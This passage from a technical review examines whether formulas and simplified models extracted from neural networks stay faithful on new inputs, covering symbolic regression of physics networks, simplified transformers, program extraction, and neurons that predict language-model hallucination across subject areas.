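The particle experiments tested whether the search could recover a law. Cranmer and colleagues then tested how a formula performs outside the data it was fitted to, using a problem with no known exact formula. Their data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. The task was to predict the overdensity δ at each halo, which is the local density minus the average density, divided by the average. A δ of 1 means twice the average density.

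The L1 penalty left a single active message component out of 100. Symbolic regression on the message and node functions then gave

δ = *C*₁ + *e*/(*C*₂ + *C*₃*M*), with *e* = Σ (*C*₄ + *M*ⱼ)/(*C*₅ + (*C*₆*r*ⱼ)^*C*₇).

*M* is the halo's own mass, and the sum runs over its neighbours, with masses *M*ⱼ and distances *r*ⱼ. After the researchers refitted the seven constants to the data, the average error was 0.088. A formula they designed by hand, based on the total mass within a fixed distance, had an error of 0.121.

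The new formula approximately sums the mass within a certain distance, with a slightly gradual cutoff. The fitted exponent *C*₇ is about 20, which is high enough that a neighbour's contribution stays nearly constant up to that distance and then drops to almost nothing.

Cranmer and colleagues then removed every halo with δ above 1, a fifth of the data, and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. The search returned an expression of the same form. They fitted its constants to the remaining halos and compared average errors.

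| | Fitting data (δ up to 1) | Held-out data (δ above 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on the fitting data, but its error more than doubled in the crowded regions, while the formula's rose by 10%.

One likely reason is that overdensity measures nearby mass, so a sum over neighbours has roughly the right form at any density. A crowded region also contains many pairs of halos with masses and distances like those in the training data. The main difference is that the sum is larger, and the formula is linear in that sum. The network had to learn this linear relationship from examples, and none of them had sums that large.

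The result comes from one comparison, with one simulation and one way of dividing the data. The held-out halos came from the same simulated universe as the others, so the test doesn't show whether the formula would hold in a universe with, say, a different amount of dark matter. Cranmer and colleagues also don't give the hand-designed formula's error in the held-out region, so we can't tell whether any sensible short formula would have worked there too.

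The comparison supports predictive accuracy, one of the three meanings of "generalises". It also gives a little support to stable selection, since the search found the same expression with and without the dense halos. But it is evidence against fidelity. If the network is off by 0.142 on average and the formula by 0.089, their predictions must differ by at least 0.053 on average. A physicist who wants a law can use the formula because it predicted dark matter more accurately than the network did, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to predict the network's mistakes in dense regions.

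### A transformer and five force laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

The model outputs positions, so the researchers trained it further to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its star, using data from 9,000 systems plus two labelled moments from each of 1,000 test systems. They used PySR to express the model's force predictions in terms of the two masses and the distance, and repeated this on five random samples of 1,000 predictions. The true law is *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². Apart from a constant factor, PySR returned the following:

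| Sample | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

As a control, Vafa and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple method that predicts each force from the two most similar known cases, using the true masses, positions and velocities. PySR recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples, so it could find the law when the predictions were good.

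Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The five samples, which they call "galaxies", are random draws from one test set rather than different environments. They restricted that set to moments similar to the training data. The formulas were therefore unstable even without distribution shift, which this experiment did not test.

I am also cautious about the "different laws" reading. The further-trained transformer is the same function for every sample. Formulas 2, 3 and 5 don't depend on distance and can only take values between 0.54 and 1, but the simulated orbits range in size from 0.3 to 42 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, which changes the true force by a factor of nearly 20,000. More likely, no short formula fits the transformer's predictions, and PySR returned a different poor approximation each time. If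 so, the transformer still fails the test, but we learn little from the five formulas about what it computes instead.

### What could explain the contrast

The two experiments differ in at least three ways. First, the graph network adds up messages between pairs of particles, while a transformer has no such built-in structure. Second, Cranmer and colleagues gave their network the masses and trained it to predict accelerations, which follow directly from forces. Vafa and colleagues gave their transformer past positions and trained it to predict the next one, which it can do without forces by working out the shape of the orbit and continuing along it. Third, Cranmer and colleagues fitted the formula to an internal part of the network, while Vafa and colleagues fitted it to outputs on a new task after further training, which is a harder test.

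Some evidence suggests that architecture matters. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of real orbits for 31 bodies in the solar system. They built in Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and third law (the forces between two bodies are equal and opposite), and let the network learn the masses. Symbolic regression then returned Newton's law of gravitation, which predicted the orbits more accurately than the network did. Lemos and colleagues argue that the formula should work at any scale, even for galaxies, because it is correct. This argument is sound for Newton's law because centuries of other evidence support it within its known limits, but it would be much weaker for a new formula checked only on the same 31 bodies.

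But an ordinary transformer can represent forces if it is trained differently. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from the token representations with an R² of only 0.86, so the model had only imprecise positions from which to calculate distances.

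Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on a simpler version of the problem, using continuous coordinates with added noise. They also varied how many past positions the model could use. Two are enough in principle, because they give the planet's position and velocity, and Newton's laws determine the rest.

| Past positions available | R² of probe for force | R² of probe for shape of ellipse |
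|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The model's activations gave a precise reading of the force when it was given two positions, but of the orbit's ellipse instead when it was given 100. The model given 100 positions predicted future positions more accurately, so choosing the model with the lowest error would have meant choosing the one whose activations did not give a precise reading of the force.

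This supports the second explanation, that the task and the available inputs determine whether a network learns a force law. It isn't conclusive, because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, and Liu and colleagues didn't extract a formula. They speculate that a force-based model would do better on unfamiliar orbits.

### Formulas for problems without a known law

Most networks are trained on problems where nobody knows the right formula, or whether a short one exists. Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026), in *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, studied one such problem, which is to tell quark jets from gluon jets. Jets are sprays of particles produced in collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, and each starts from either a quark or a gluon. A graph network sorted simulated jets into the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.902.

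Vent and colleagues didn't fit formulas to this network directly. They trained small networks on a few quantities that physicists already use, and then ran PySR on the outputs of those. Their best formula for the number of particles in the jet, *n*, was

probability of a quark = 0.94 tanh(21,036(0.005 + 1/*n*)³).

The formula has nine nodes by the paper's count and an AUROC of 0.839. Adding a measure of how energy spreads around the jet's centre raised the AUROC to 0.860 in a formula limited to 22 nodes.

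Most of the gap to 0.902 comes from the choice of inputs. A small network that used only *n* scored 0.841, so turning it into a formula barely lowered the score. A small network that used seven standard quantities reached 0.884, and Vent and colleagues estimate that a formula with all seven would need at least 40 nodes.

Formulas with the same AUROC can also give different outputs. The much simpler 17.7/*n* also has an AUROC of 0.839, because both formulas fall steadily as *n* rises and so rank all jets in the same order. They would therefore tie on any other set of jets. But for a jet with 10 particles, the longer formula gives a probability of 0.94, while the simpler one gives 1.77, which isn't a valid probability.

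Vent and colleagues trained their network on jets from one simulator, Pythia, and repeated their analysis of its internal features on jets from another, Herwig. The main directions of variation carried over well, although the network classified Herwig jets less accurately. The formula scores above are for the Pythia data, so they don't show whether the formulas would carry over. This matters because the differences between quark and gluon jets depend strongly on how a simulator models the spray.

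In materials science and chemistry, *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026) extracts formulas from graph networks and finds that the original networks generally have the lowest errors. The formulas can also be long. In one case, cutting the number of coefficients and terms from 397 to 304 raised the test error from 0.0027 to 0.0049 electronvolts. These figures don't show how accurate a formula would be on materials unlike those it was fitted to.

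Without a known law, noise can also hide which of two formulas is right, as with Newton's formula and the relativistic one at low speeds. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) makes the same point with sin *x* and a polynomial approximation. This problem arises for a formula extracted from a network even when the original data are clean, because the network's own errors act as noise in the values the search fits.

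## Do simplified versions of transformers still match them on new inputs?

Simplified transformers usually match the originals less closely on new inputs. How much less depends on the simplification and on how the inputs change. This match between a simplified model and the original is called fidelity. The dark matter formula lost fidelity in crowded regions, although its predictions stayed accurate.

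### Three blocks of a language model as formulas

Tan and colleagues replaced three of the 28 MLP blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with formulas fitted on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They first used principal component analysis to compress each block's inputs to 32 numbers and its 1,536 outputs to 8. They then used PySR to find 24 formulas, one for each compressed output.

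They measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better.

| Version of the model | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
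| Original | 10.62 | – |
| Compressed inputs and outputs, original blocks | 13.73 | 3.11 |
| Compressed inputs and outputs, formulas | 13.76 | 3.14 |
| Blocks replaced with identity functions | 17.59 | 6.97 |

Tan and colleagues found that compressing a block to 32 inputs and 8 outputs caused 99% of the drop in performance. Replacing the compressed block with formulas caused almost no further drop. They conclude that the formulas capture what the block does within the reduced space, and that better compression might improve the result.

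That conclusion needs another control. If the eight remaining output components hardly affected the model's predictions, a bad formula would change them as little as a good one. Replacing each block's output with a constant would have tested this. The identity functions don't test it, because they return their input unchanged and the model then adds that input to the running list, rather than adding nothing or a constant.

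The paper's main text and appendix also differ on which part of WikiText-2 Tan and colleagues used for fitting. This probably matters little, because they report results for both parts, and on each the formulas do about 45% as much damage as the identity functions. But both parts come from the same source, and they acknowledge that the damage may be greater on other kinds of text, which they didn't test.

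Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts the text, not how closely it matches the original model. Two models can have the same perplexity and make different mistakes, so these figures are weak evidence of fidelity even on Wikipedia articles.

### Formulas for a model's arithmetic

Tan and colleagues also looked for formulas that describe a whole model's answers. They asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in a string of six binary digits. A script extracted the final number from each reply, and PySR searched for a formula that predicted it.

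For every task except counting, the correct formula was on the Pareto front, but PySR's score favoured a longer one. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that the model is mostly right, with some systematic errors. The data must have contained some wrong answers, since a longer formula could not have improved on a correct one that had no error. It is less clear that the extra terms describe a pattern in the model's errors.

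For multiplication, the chosen formula was

*x*₁(*x*₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin *x*₀)).

For 484 × 726, the formula gives about 351,219, close to the true answer of 351,384. But the denominator of its fraction is almost zero when *x*₀ is 132, 223, 842 or 933. With the printed constants, the formula gives about −759,000 for 223 × 500, instead of 111,500. Those constants are rounded, and small changes in them would alter this result enormously, but the extra term would still be at least half as large as the true product.

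Llama seems unlikely to have special difficulty with exactly these four numbers. The search may have used the sine to fit one or two very wrong answers, or cases where the script extracted the wrong number from a reply. Researchers could test this by asking the model to multiply by 132, 223, 842 and 933, or by refitting the formula to new questions and checking whether the sine reappears. Tan and colleagues report neither test.

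The other formulas are also hard to accept as descriptions of the model. As printed, the temperature formula converts 30 °C to about 32 °F instead of 86 °F. This is hard to reconcile with the model's mostly correct answers, and the formula may contain a misprint. The counting formula ignores the last two digits and gives about −4.8 for 000000. Tan and colleagues suggest that the trouble with counting might relate to theoretical limits on transformers, but those limits concern strings of any length. There are only 64 strings of six binary digits, so a complete list of the model's answers would have been more informative than a formula.

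### A direct test with brackets and code

A better test compares the predictions of the simplified and original networks on new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, did this for the heads that carry out a transformer's attention step. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and another called a key for each token it can draw on. It takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. The researchers tried three simplifications:

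- Compression keeps only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most.
- Clustering replaces each key or query with the nearest of a small set of typical ones.
- One-hot attention makes the head take all its information from the best-matching token.

They fitted the first two to 1,000 training sequences. One-hot attention doesn't depend on any data.

The main task used strings of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] { } ), with 20 types of bracket. A small transformer trained on strings nested at most ten deep had to predict which bracket closes next. It was almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

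Compressing the keys and queries from 32 dimensions to four left nearly 100% of predictions unchanged on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the simplified network often made different predictions from the original, which was still almost always right. Someone who tested only familiar arrangements would have concluded that four dimensions were enough, and would have underestimated how well the original network handles new ones.

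To close a bracket, the network works out how deeply nested the current position is and then finds the latest open bracket at that depth. The simplified versions preserved whether the depth was odd or even but blurred its exact value, which may explain why the attention head often picked a bracket two levels off. The coarse information was usually enough on familiar strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network may handle deeper nesting using extra directions that hardly varied in the training strings, so compression would have discarded them.

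The version with one-hot attention matched the original transformer on everything except more deeply nested inputs, where it differed in the opposite direction and was slightly more accurate than the original.

The researchers then trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java code and compressed one attention head at a time. They counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly. They also tested SCAN, an artificial task of translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands.

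| Training data | New inputs | Did agreement with the original fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | New arrangements | Yes, except with one-hot attention |
| Brackets | Deeper nesting | Yes, with all three simplifications |
| Java | JavaScript, PHP and Go | Yes |
| Java | Deeper nesting | No clear difference |
| SCAN | New combinations with "jump" | No clear difference |
| SCAN | Longer sequences | Slightly |

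In the code experiment, simplifying one attention head, which seems to help copy words from earlier in the text, caused the largest drop in agreement with the original network. With 16 of the head's 64 dimensions left, the simplified network matched the original on 75% of the characters in repeated words in Java, and on as few as 61% in the other languages. This is less worrying than the bracket case, where the problem did not show up on familiar data, because this simplification was already poor on Java. Agreement dropped less for predictions of spaces and Java keywords, which probably depend more on nearby characters.

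Some simplifications show no gap on new inputs. In SCAN, the training data included "jump" only as a single word, yet a simplification fitted to those data still worked on commands that combined "jump" with other words. Earlier research had found that networks that do well on this test represent "jump" much like other verbs. If this network does the same, the new inputs used directions that the fitting data already covered, which is roughly what the transfer theorem requires.

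Unfamiliar inputs may also make a network less certain, so any disturbance of the same size would change more of its predictions. Counting only correct predictions doesn't rule this out, because a network can be right by a narrow margin. Comparing the simplifications with random disturbances would separate the two explanations. Friedman and colleagues studied only small networks and simplified one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps.

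This suggests that the compression step in Tan and colleagues' method, which works much like Friedman and colleagues', could cause most of the added error when the formulas are applied to new kinds of text.

### Behaviour that familiar inputs don't reveal

Later experiments on other networks had similar results. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) fitted a sparse autoencoder to a small network and then gradually changed the inputs. The mismatch between the autoencoder and the network grew steadily as the inputs changed more, while a version that adapted to the new data stayed close to the network. *Faithful to What?* (2025) used a linear surrogate to imitate a network trained on California housing data from the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity held up in the top tenth of incomes but collapsed in the bottom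 tenth, where the network's behaviour was much less linear, so testing only on higher incomes would have missed the problem.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules always gave the same answer on the training data. One checks for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other checks that the brackets are properly nested. The rules disagree on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but is not properly nested.

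Some networks followed one rule on these strings, some followed the other, and a third group judged by the first bracket alone. That shortcut would have misclassified half of the invalid strings in the familiar data, yet these networks were at least 99% accurate there. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked up the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. A surrogate fitted to such a network's answers on familiar strings could match them perfectly without revealing the shortcut.

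Networks whose attention tracked nesting on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones, even though some of the attention heads that tracked it worked against the rule. When the researchers disabled heads, the effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated. An internal pattern can therefore help predict a network's behaviour on new inputs without correctly explaining how the network produces it.

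*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, proposes testing explanations on input shifts that break the shortcuts but leave the supposed mechanism intact. The strings in this experiment come close to such a test.

### A transformer built to become a program

Another approach is to design the network so that it needs little simplification. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Discrete Transformer, which stores each block's output as a separate number instead of adding it to a shared list. By the end of training, each attention head copies one value from one position, and each small MLP block reads only two numbers.

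The researchers then turn the trained network into a Python program.

1. They check whether each attention head follows a simple pattern, such as copying the value one place back or the largest recent value.
2. PySR finds a formula for each small MLP block.
3. They trace back from the output and keep only the steps that contribute to it.

One network learned to report whether exactly one of the last two binary digits was 1. The program extracted from it simplifies to *x*ₜ + *x*ₜ₋₁ − 2*x*ₜ*x*ₜ₋₁, which is correct for zeros and ones.

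On 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, the extracted programs were 100% accurate on test data after rounding. Their accuracy was 99% on binary addition, 98% on checking brackets, 67% on binary division by three, and 2% on simulating a magnetic force. In networks with more parts than they needed, an L1 penalty on the final weights shortened the programs considerably, in one case from 78 lines to 22, with little loss of accuracy.

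These results are all for sequences of a fixed length, ten by default. Zhang and colleagues report no test on longer sequences, and some of the programs would probably fail one. For example, the program for running totals adds the current value to the one nine places back. This makes sense if the ten inputs come first and the totals follow, because the next input is then always nine places before the latest total. With 12 inputs, the next input would be 11 places back, so the program would add the wrong number.

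The network would probably make the same mistake, because its attention head had also converged on nine places. The program would still be faithful to the network, although both would be wrong. A person reading the program can see the 9, work out where it comes from, and correct it. They can't do anything comparable with 24 formulas over Qwen's principal components.

### Designing for extraction or simplifying afterwards

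The Discrete Transformer's program matches its network much more closely than the formulas match Qwen. It reproduces nearly everything the network does, so less unexplained behavior can appear when inputs change. But the design greatly limits what the network can do. A small version failed to learn a rule about three digits when each MLP block could take only two inputs, and learned it when the researchers allowed three. Zhang and colleagues note that tasks which combine information from many positions may need more layers as sequences get longer. Networks of this kind cannot yet replace a general language model.

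The design doesn't explain an existing model either. The network normally used arithmetic to find the larger of two numbers, but when Zhang and colleagues removed the MLP blocks, it copied the larger number with attention instead. Both methods give the right answer, so a program extracted from one network doesn't show how another network solves the same task.

A bank that wants to understand a loan model already in use has to simplify it or train a more readable network to imitate it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation drawn from such a replacement is first of all an explanation of the replacement. The two networks could agree on every test and still work differently, and the replacement's readable parts may correspond to nothing in the original. The bank would therefore have to compare the two on applicants unlike those used to train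 the imitation, and even then it would know only whether they agree on the kinds of applicant it had tried.

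## Do a few selected neurons still predict hallucination in other subject areas?

A few selected neurons still predict hallucination on other factual questions, though less accurately, but they mostly fail on other kinds of task, such as judging the tone of financial news. Gao and colleagues reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a language model's neurons can predict whether it will hallucinate, even on questions unlike those in the training data. Two other groups re-examined this claim. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tried the same approach on tasks ranging from law to computer code. Cavus and colleagues asked whether other neurons would have predicted hallucination just as well.

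### How Gao and colleagues selected the neurons

A neuron's activation doesn't show how much the neuron affects the rest of the network, because the MLP block multiplies it by a set of output weights before adding the result to the running list. Gao and colleagues therefore used a score called CETT, which compares one neuron's effect with that of its whole block:

contribution = length of the vector the neuron adds / length of the vector the whole block adds.

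For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and output weights of 0.3 and 0.4 adds the vector (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. If the block's total output has a length of 20, the neuron's contribution is 0.05. The score is never negative, so it measures how strongly a neuron acts but not in which direction.

To get training examples, Gao and colleagues asked each model general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, ten times each, with some randomness in the replies. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, leaving out those where it replied that it didn't know. GPT-4o, another language model, then marked the words in each reply that gave the answer, such as "Canberra" in "The capital is Canberra".

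For each reply, they averaged each neuron's contribution over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens. The answer tokens of wrong replies were the positive examples. The answer tokens of correct replies and the other tokens of all replies were negative examples, which discourages the probe from using neurons that are active in every answer or every sentence. They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to all the neurons and called those with positive weights H-neurons. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, this left about 35 of 348,160 neurons.

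Requiring ten matching results removes lucky guesses, but it may also make the two groups differ in more than whether the answers are correct. A question that a model gets wrong ten times out of ten is probably about something obscure, so the probe might partly detect obscurity.

### Accuracy on other factual questions

Gao and colleagues tested the probes without refitting them, using one reply per question. Besides TriviaQA, they used NQ-Open (general questions from the web), BioASQ (biomedical questions), and questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". For comparison, they trained probes on equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives accuracy in percent, with results for the random neurons in brackets.

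| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
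| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

Averaged over the six models, the selected neurons' accuracy in predicting hallucination fell from 79% on TriviaQA to 69% on NQ-Open and 71% on BioASQ. Their lead over random neurons shrank from 16 percentage points to 12 on NQ-Open and 13 on BioASQ. Performance dropped no more on BioASQ's medical questions than on NQ-Open, which is another set of general questions. This supports the claim that the selected neurons still predict hallucination when the subject changes.

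The random neurons also predicted hallucination better than chance, which suggests that many neurons carry some of the signal. The selected neurons did better than the random ones, so the selection was useful, but this doesn't show that hallucination depends on the selected neurons.

The results for invented things are harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B's probe scored 43.1%, lower than its random neurons, and Gao and colleagues don't explain why. The other models' high scores may overstate their probes' ability. Any confident answer about a nonexistent medicine is a hallucination, and the paper doesn't make clear how many non-hallucinated replies this set contained. If there were few, a probe that flagged every reply would score close to 100%. Such an imbalance would also explain why the random neurons in Mistral-7B reached 80.9% here but no more than 62% elsewhere.

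Gao and colleagues also applied the probes to the base version of each model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The AUROC was above chance for all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ. The probes kept much of their predictive power when the network changed but the kind of question stayed the same.

### From trivia to law, finance and code

Vaddi and Vaddi used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six areas, which they call domains:

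- General: TriviaQA questions with free-text answers.
- Law: choosing which of five statements gives a court's holding.
- Finance: sorting phrases from financial news into three kinds of sentiment.
- Science: school questions with four options.
- Morality: a two-way judgement about everyday behaviour.
- Code: deciding whether a piece of code has a security flaw.

In every area, any wrong answer counted as a hallucination. For each model and area, the researchers trained a probe, an L1-penalised logistic regression on the neurons' contributions, and chose the penalty strength by five-fold cross-validation within that area. They then tested each probe on held-out examples from its own area and on the other five areas. With five models, this gave 30 tests within an area and 150 across areas.

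The average AUROC was 0.783 within an area and 0.563 across areas. The probes' advantage over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) therefore fell by 78%, from 0.283 to 0.063. Vaddi and Vaddi describe the loss as about 28%, which is the drop relative to the full AUROC of 0.783. The next table gives the average over the five models for each pair.

| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
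|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morality | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

Even probes trained on code barely worked on code. Without code, performance still drops across areas, with the other five areas averaging 0.823 within an area and 0.590 across areas. Every model showed this gap, from 0.160 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 for Phi-3.5-mini, and it didn't shrink steadily with model size.

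Law and science are the main exception. Probes transferred fairly well between them, and in Mistral-7B almost as well as within each area (0.873 from law to science and 0.845 from science to law). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both areas involve structured logical reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the probes may respond to something about answering multiple-choice questions, since these are the only two areas where the model chooses from four or five listed options.

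Some probes did much worse than chance. A probe trained on code in Nemotron-4B had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi take such results as evidence that neurons that predict errors in one area predict correct answers in another. But this probe's AUROC on code was only 0.563, so it barely predicted errors even in the area it was trained on.

The probe may have detected which answer the model was giving. If a model says "yes" too often when asked whether code has a flaw, and "no" too often when asked whether an action is wrong, most of its mistakes on code will be "yes" answers and most of its moral mistakes will be "no" answers. A probe that detects "yes" would then predict mistakes on code and correct answers on morality. Comparing the probe's scores for "yes" and "no" answers would test this.

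The individual figures are also unreliable. Some test sets were small, with only 26 moral judgements for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's score within finance is 0.890 in the main results but 0.662 in the paper's robustness analysis (95% interval 0.529 to 0.777). The average over all 30 tests within an area is nearly the same in both analyses (0.783 and 0.793), so the overall gap is better supported than any single pair.

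### Transfer between three sets of questions

Cavus and colleagues returned to factual questions, taking 2,000 from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. They asked each question ten times to Gemma 3 4B, which Gao and colleagues call Gemma-3-4B, and kept only the questions it answered correctly every time or never. They then trained a separate probe on each dataset and tested each probe on all three. The table gives AUROC, with balanced accuracy in brackets. Chance is 0.5 for both.

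| Trained on | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 (0.712) | 0.868 (0.781) | 0.721 (0.653) |
| BioASQ | 0.626 (0.502) | 0.969 (0.913) | 0.646 (0.500) |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 (0.622) | 0.809 (0.540) | 0.702 (0.676) |

All six transfers had an AUROC above chance. The average was 0.827 within a set and 0.726 across sets. The probes therefore lost about 31% of their advantage over chance, compared with 78% in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiments.

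Balanced accuracy is less encouraging. On the other two sets, the BioASQ probe ranked wrong answers above right ones somewhat more often than not, but its cut-off between "right" and "wrong" was useless. Setting a new cut-off would require some information about the new data. This probe was by far the best on its own questions and the worst on others, as we would expect if it relied partly on a spurious feature of BioASQ.

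Cavus and colleagues say their detection results exceed Gao and colleagues' original results on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare different quantities. Their 0.311 for TriviaQA is AUROC minus 0.5, while the original 0.149 is the accuracy of the selected neurons minus that of random neurons. They also attribute the original figures to a different model family, although the numbers match the Gemma-3-4B row in Gao and colleagues' results.

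A fairer comparison uses the accuracy of the probe trained on TriviaQA. Gao and colleagues report 76.9% on TriviaQA, 70.7% on NQ-Open and 71.0% on BioASQ. The re-examination found balanced accuracies of 71.2%, 65.3% and 78.1%. The original transfer result therefore roughly replicates with a shorter list of nine neurons.

### Five checks on a list of neurons

A probe can work on new data even if its particular neurons are arbitrary, because the L1 penalty provides no good basis for selecting one near-copy of a neuron over another. Cavus and colleagues propose five diagnostics for claims that a behaviour is located in a few neurons.

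1. Correlation: find out whether each selected neuron closely tracks any unselected one.
2. Resampling: refit the probe on at least five random resamples of the training data and compare the lists.
3. Change of penalty: refit with a squared (L2) penalty and see whether the same neurons get the largest weights.
4. Intervention: scale the selected neurons' activations up or down, and compare the effect with that of random neurons in the same layers.
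5. Overlap: select neurons separately on other datasets and models, and count how many recur.

For the second and fifth checks, they compare lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 neurons with 64 in common have a similarity of 64/136 = 0.47. The first three checks gave these results for Gemma 3 4B.

| Check | Cause for concern | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
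|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected neuron | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average similarity between resampled lists | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Neurons also ranked top with a squared penalty | Below 50% | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

Every result is concerning, though 0.69 only barely. In total, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a close partner outside the list. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the probes can detect hallucination but don't identify a unique set of neurons responsible for it.

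The three checks aren't independent, since correlation between neurons can cause all three results. Under a squared penalty, for instance, a neuron that carries a strong signal may drop out of the top ten because it shares that signal with many others. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many randomly chosen neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with some other neuron. If nearly all do, the result of the first check reflects the network as a whole more than the selected neurons.

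In the fifth check, no neuron was on the lists for all three datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons (a similarity of 0.29), TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Four is far more than chance would produce, since two random lists of this size would almost never share even one. The similarity of 0.29 is also less of a drop than it seems, because resampling TriviaQA alone reduced similarity to 0.47. One neuron, number 4146 in layer 16, was on the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists and on the BioASQ list for MedGemma, a medical version of the model.

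These results are evidence against stable selection, and so are Vaddi and Vaddi's. When they refitted their probes on the same area with different random seeds, the average similarity was 0.467. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering also changed how many neurons the method selected, from 131 to 55 for Nemotron-4B on general questions and from 71 to 171 for Phi-3.5-mini. An auditor therefore can't treat a neuron's absence from one list as evidence that the neuron is irrelevant.

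Vaddi and Vaddi conclude from the poor transfer that different areas involve different neurons. But they didn't measure the overlap between areas, and a probe can also fail because the same neurons need different weights. In Cavus and colleagues' experiments, the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists had no neurons in common, yet each probe beat chance on the other dataset's questions. Overlap and transfer therefore have to be measured separately.

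Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, tried to reduce the instability when looking for neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that predict errors in made-up academic references. They used the same contribution score but replaced the lasso with an elastic net and added stability selection, with 20 random half-samples and a threshold of 60%. This left between 30 and 224 neurons with positive weights out of about 1.77 million, depending on the part of the reference. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed the threshold.

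### What happens when researchers suppress the neurons

Suppressing or amplifying the selected neurons helps to test whether "these neurons cause hallucination" is a faithful description of the network.

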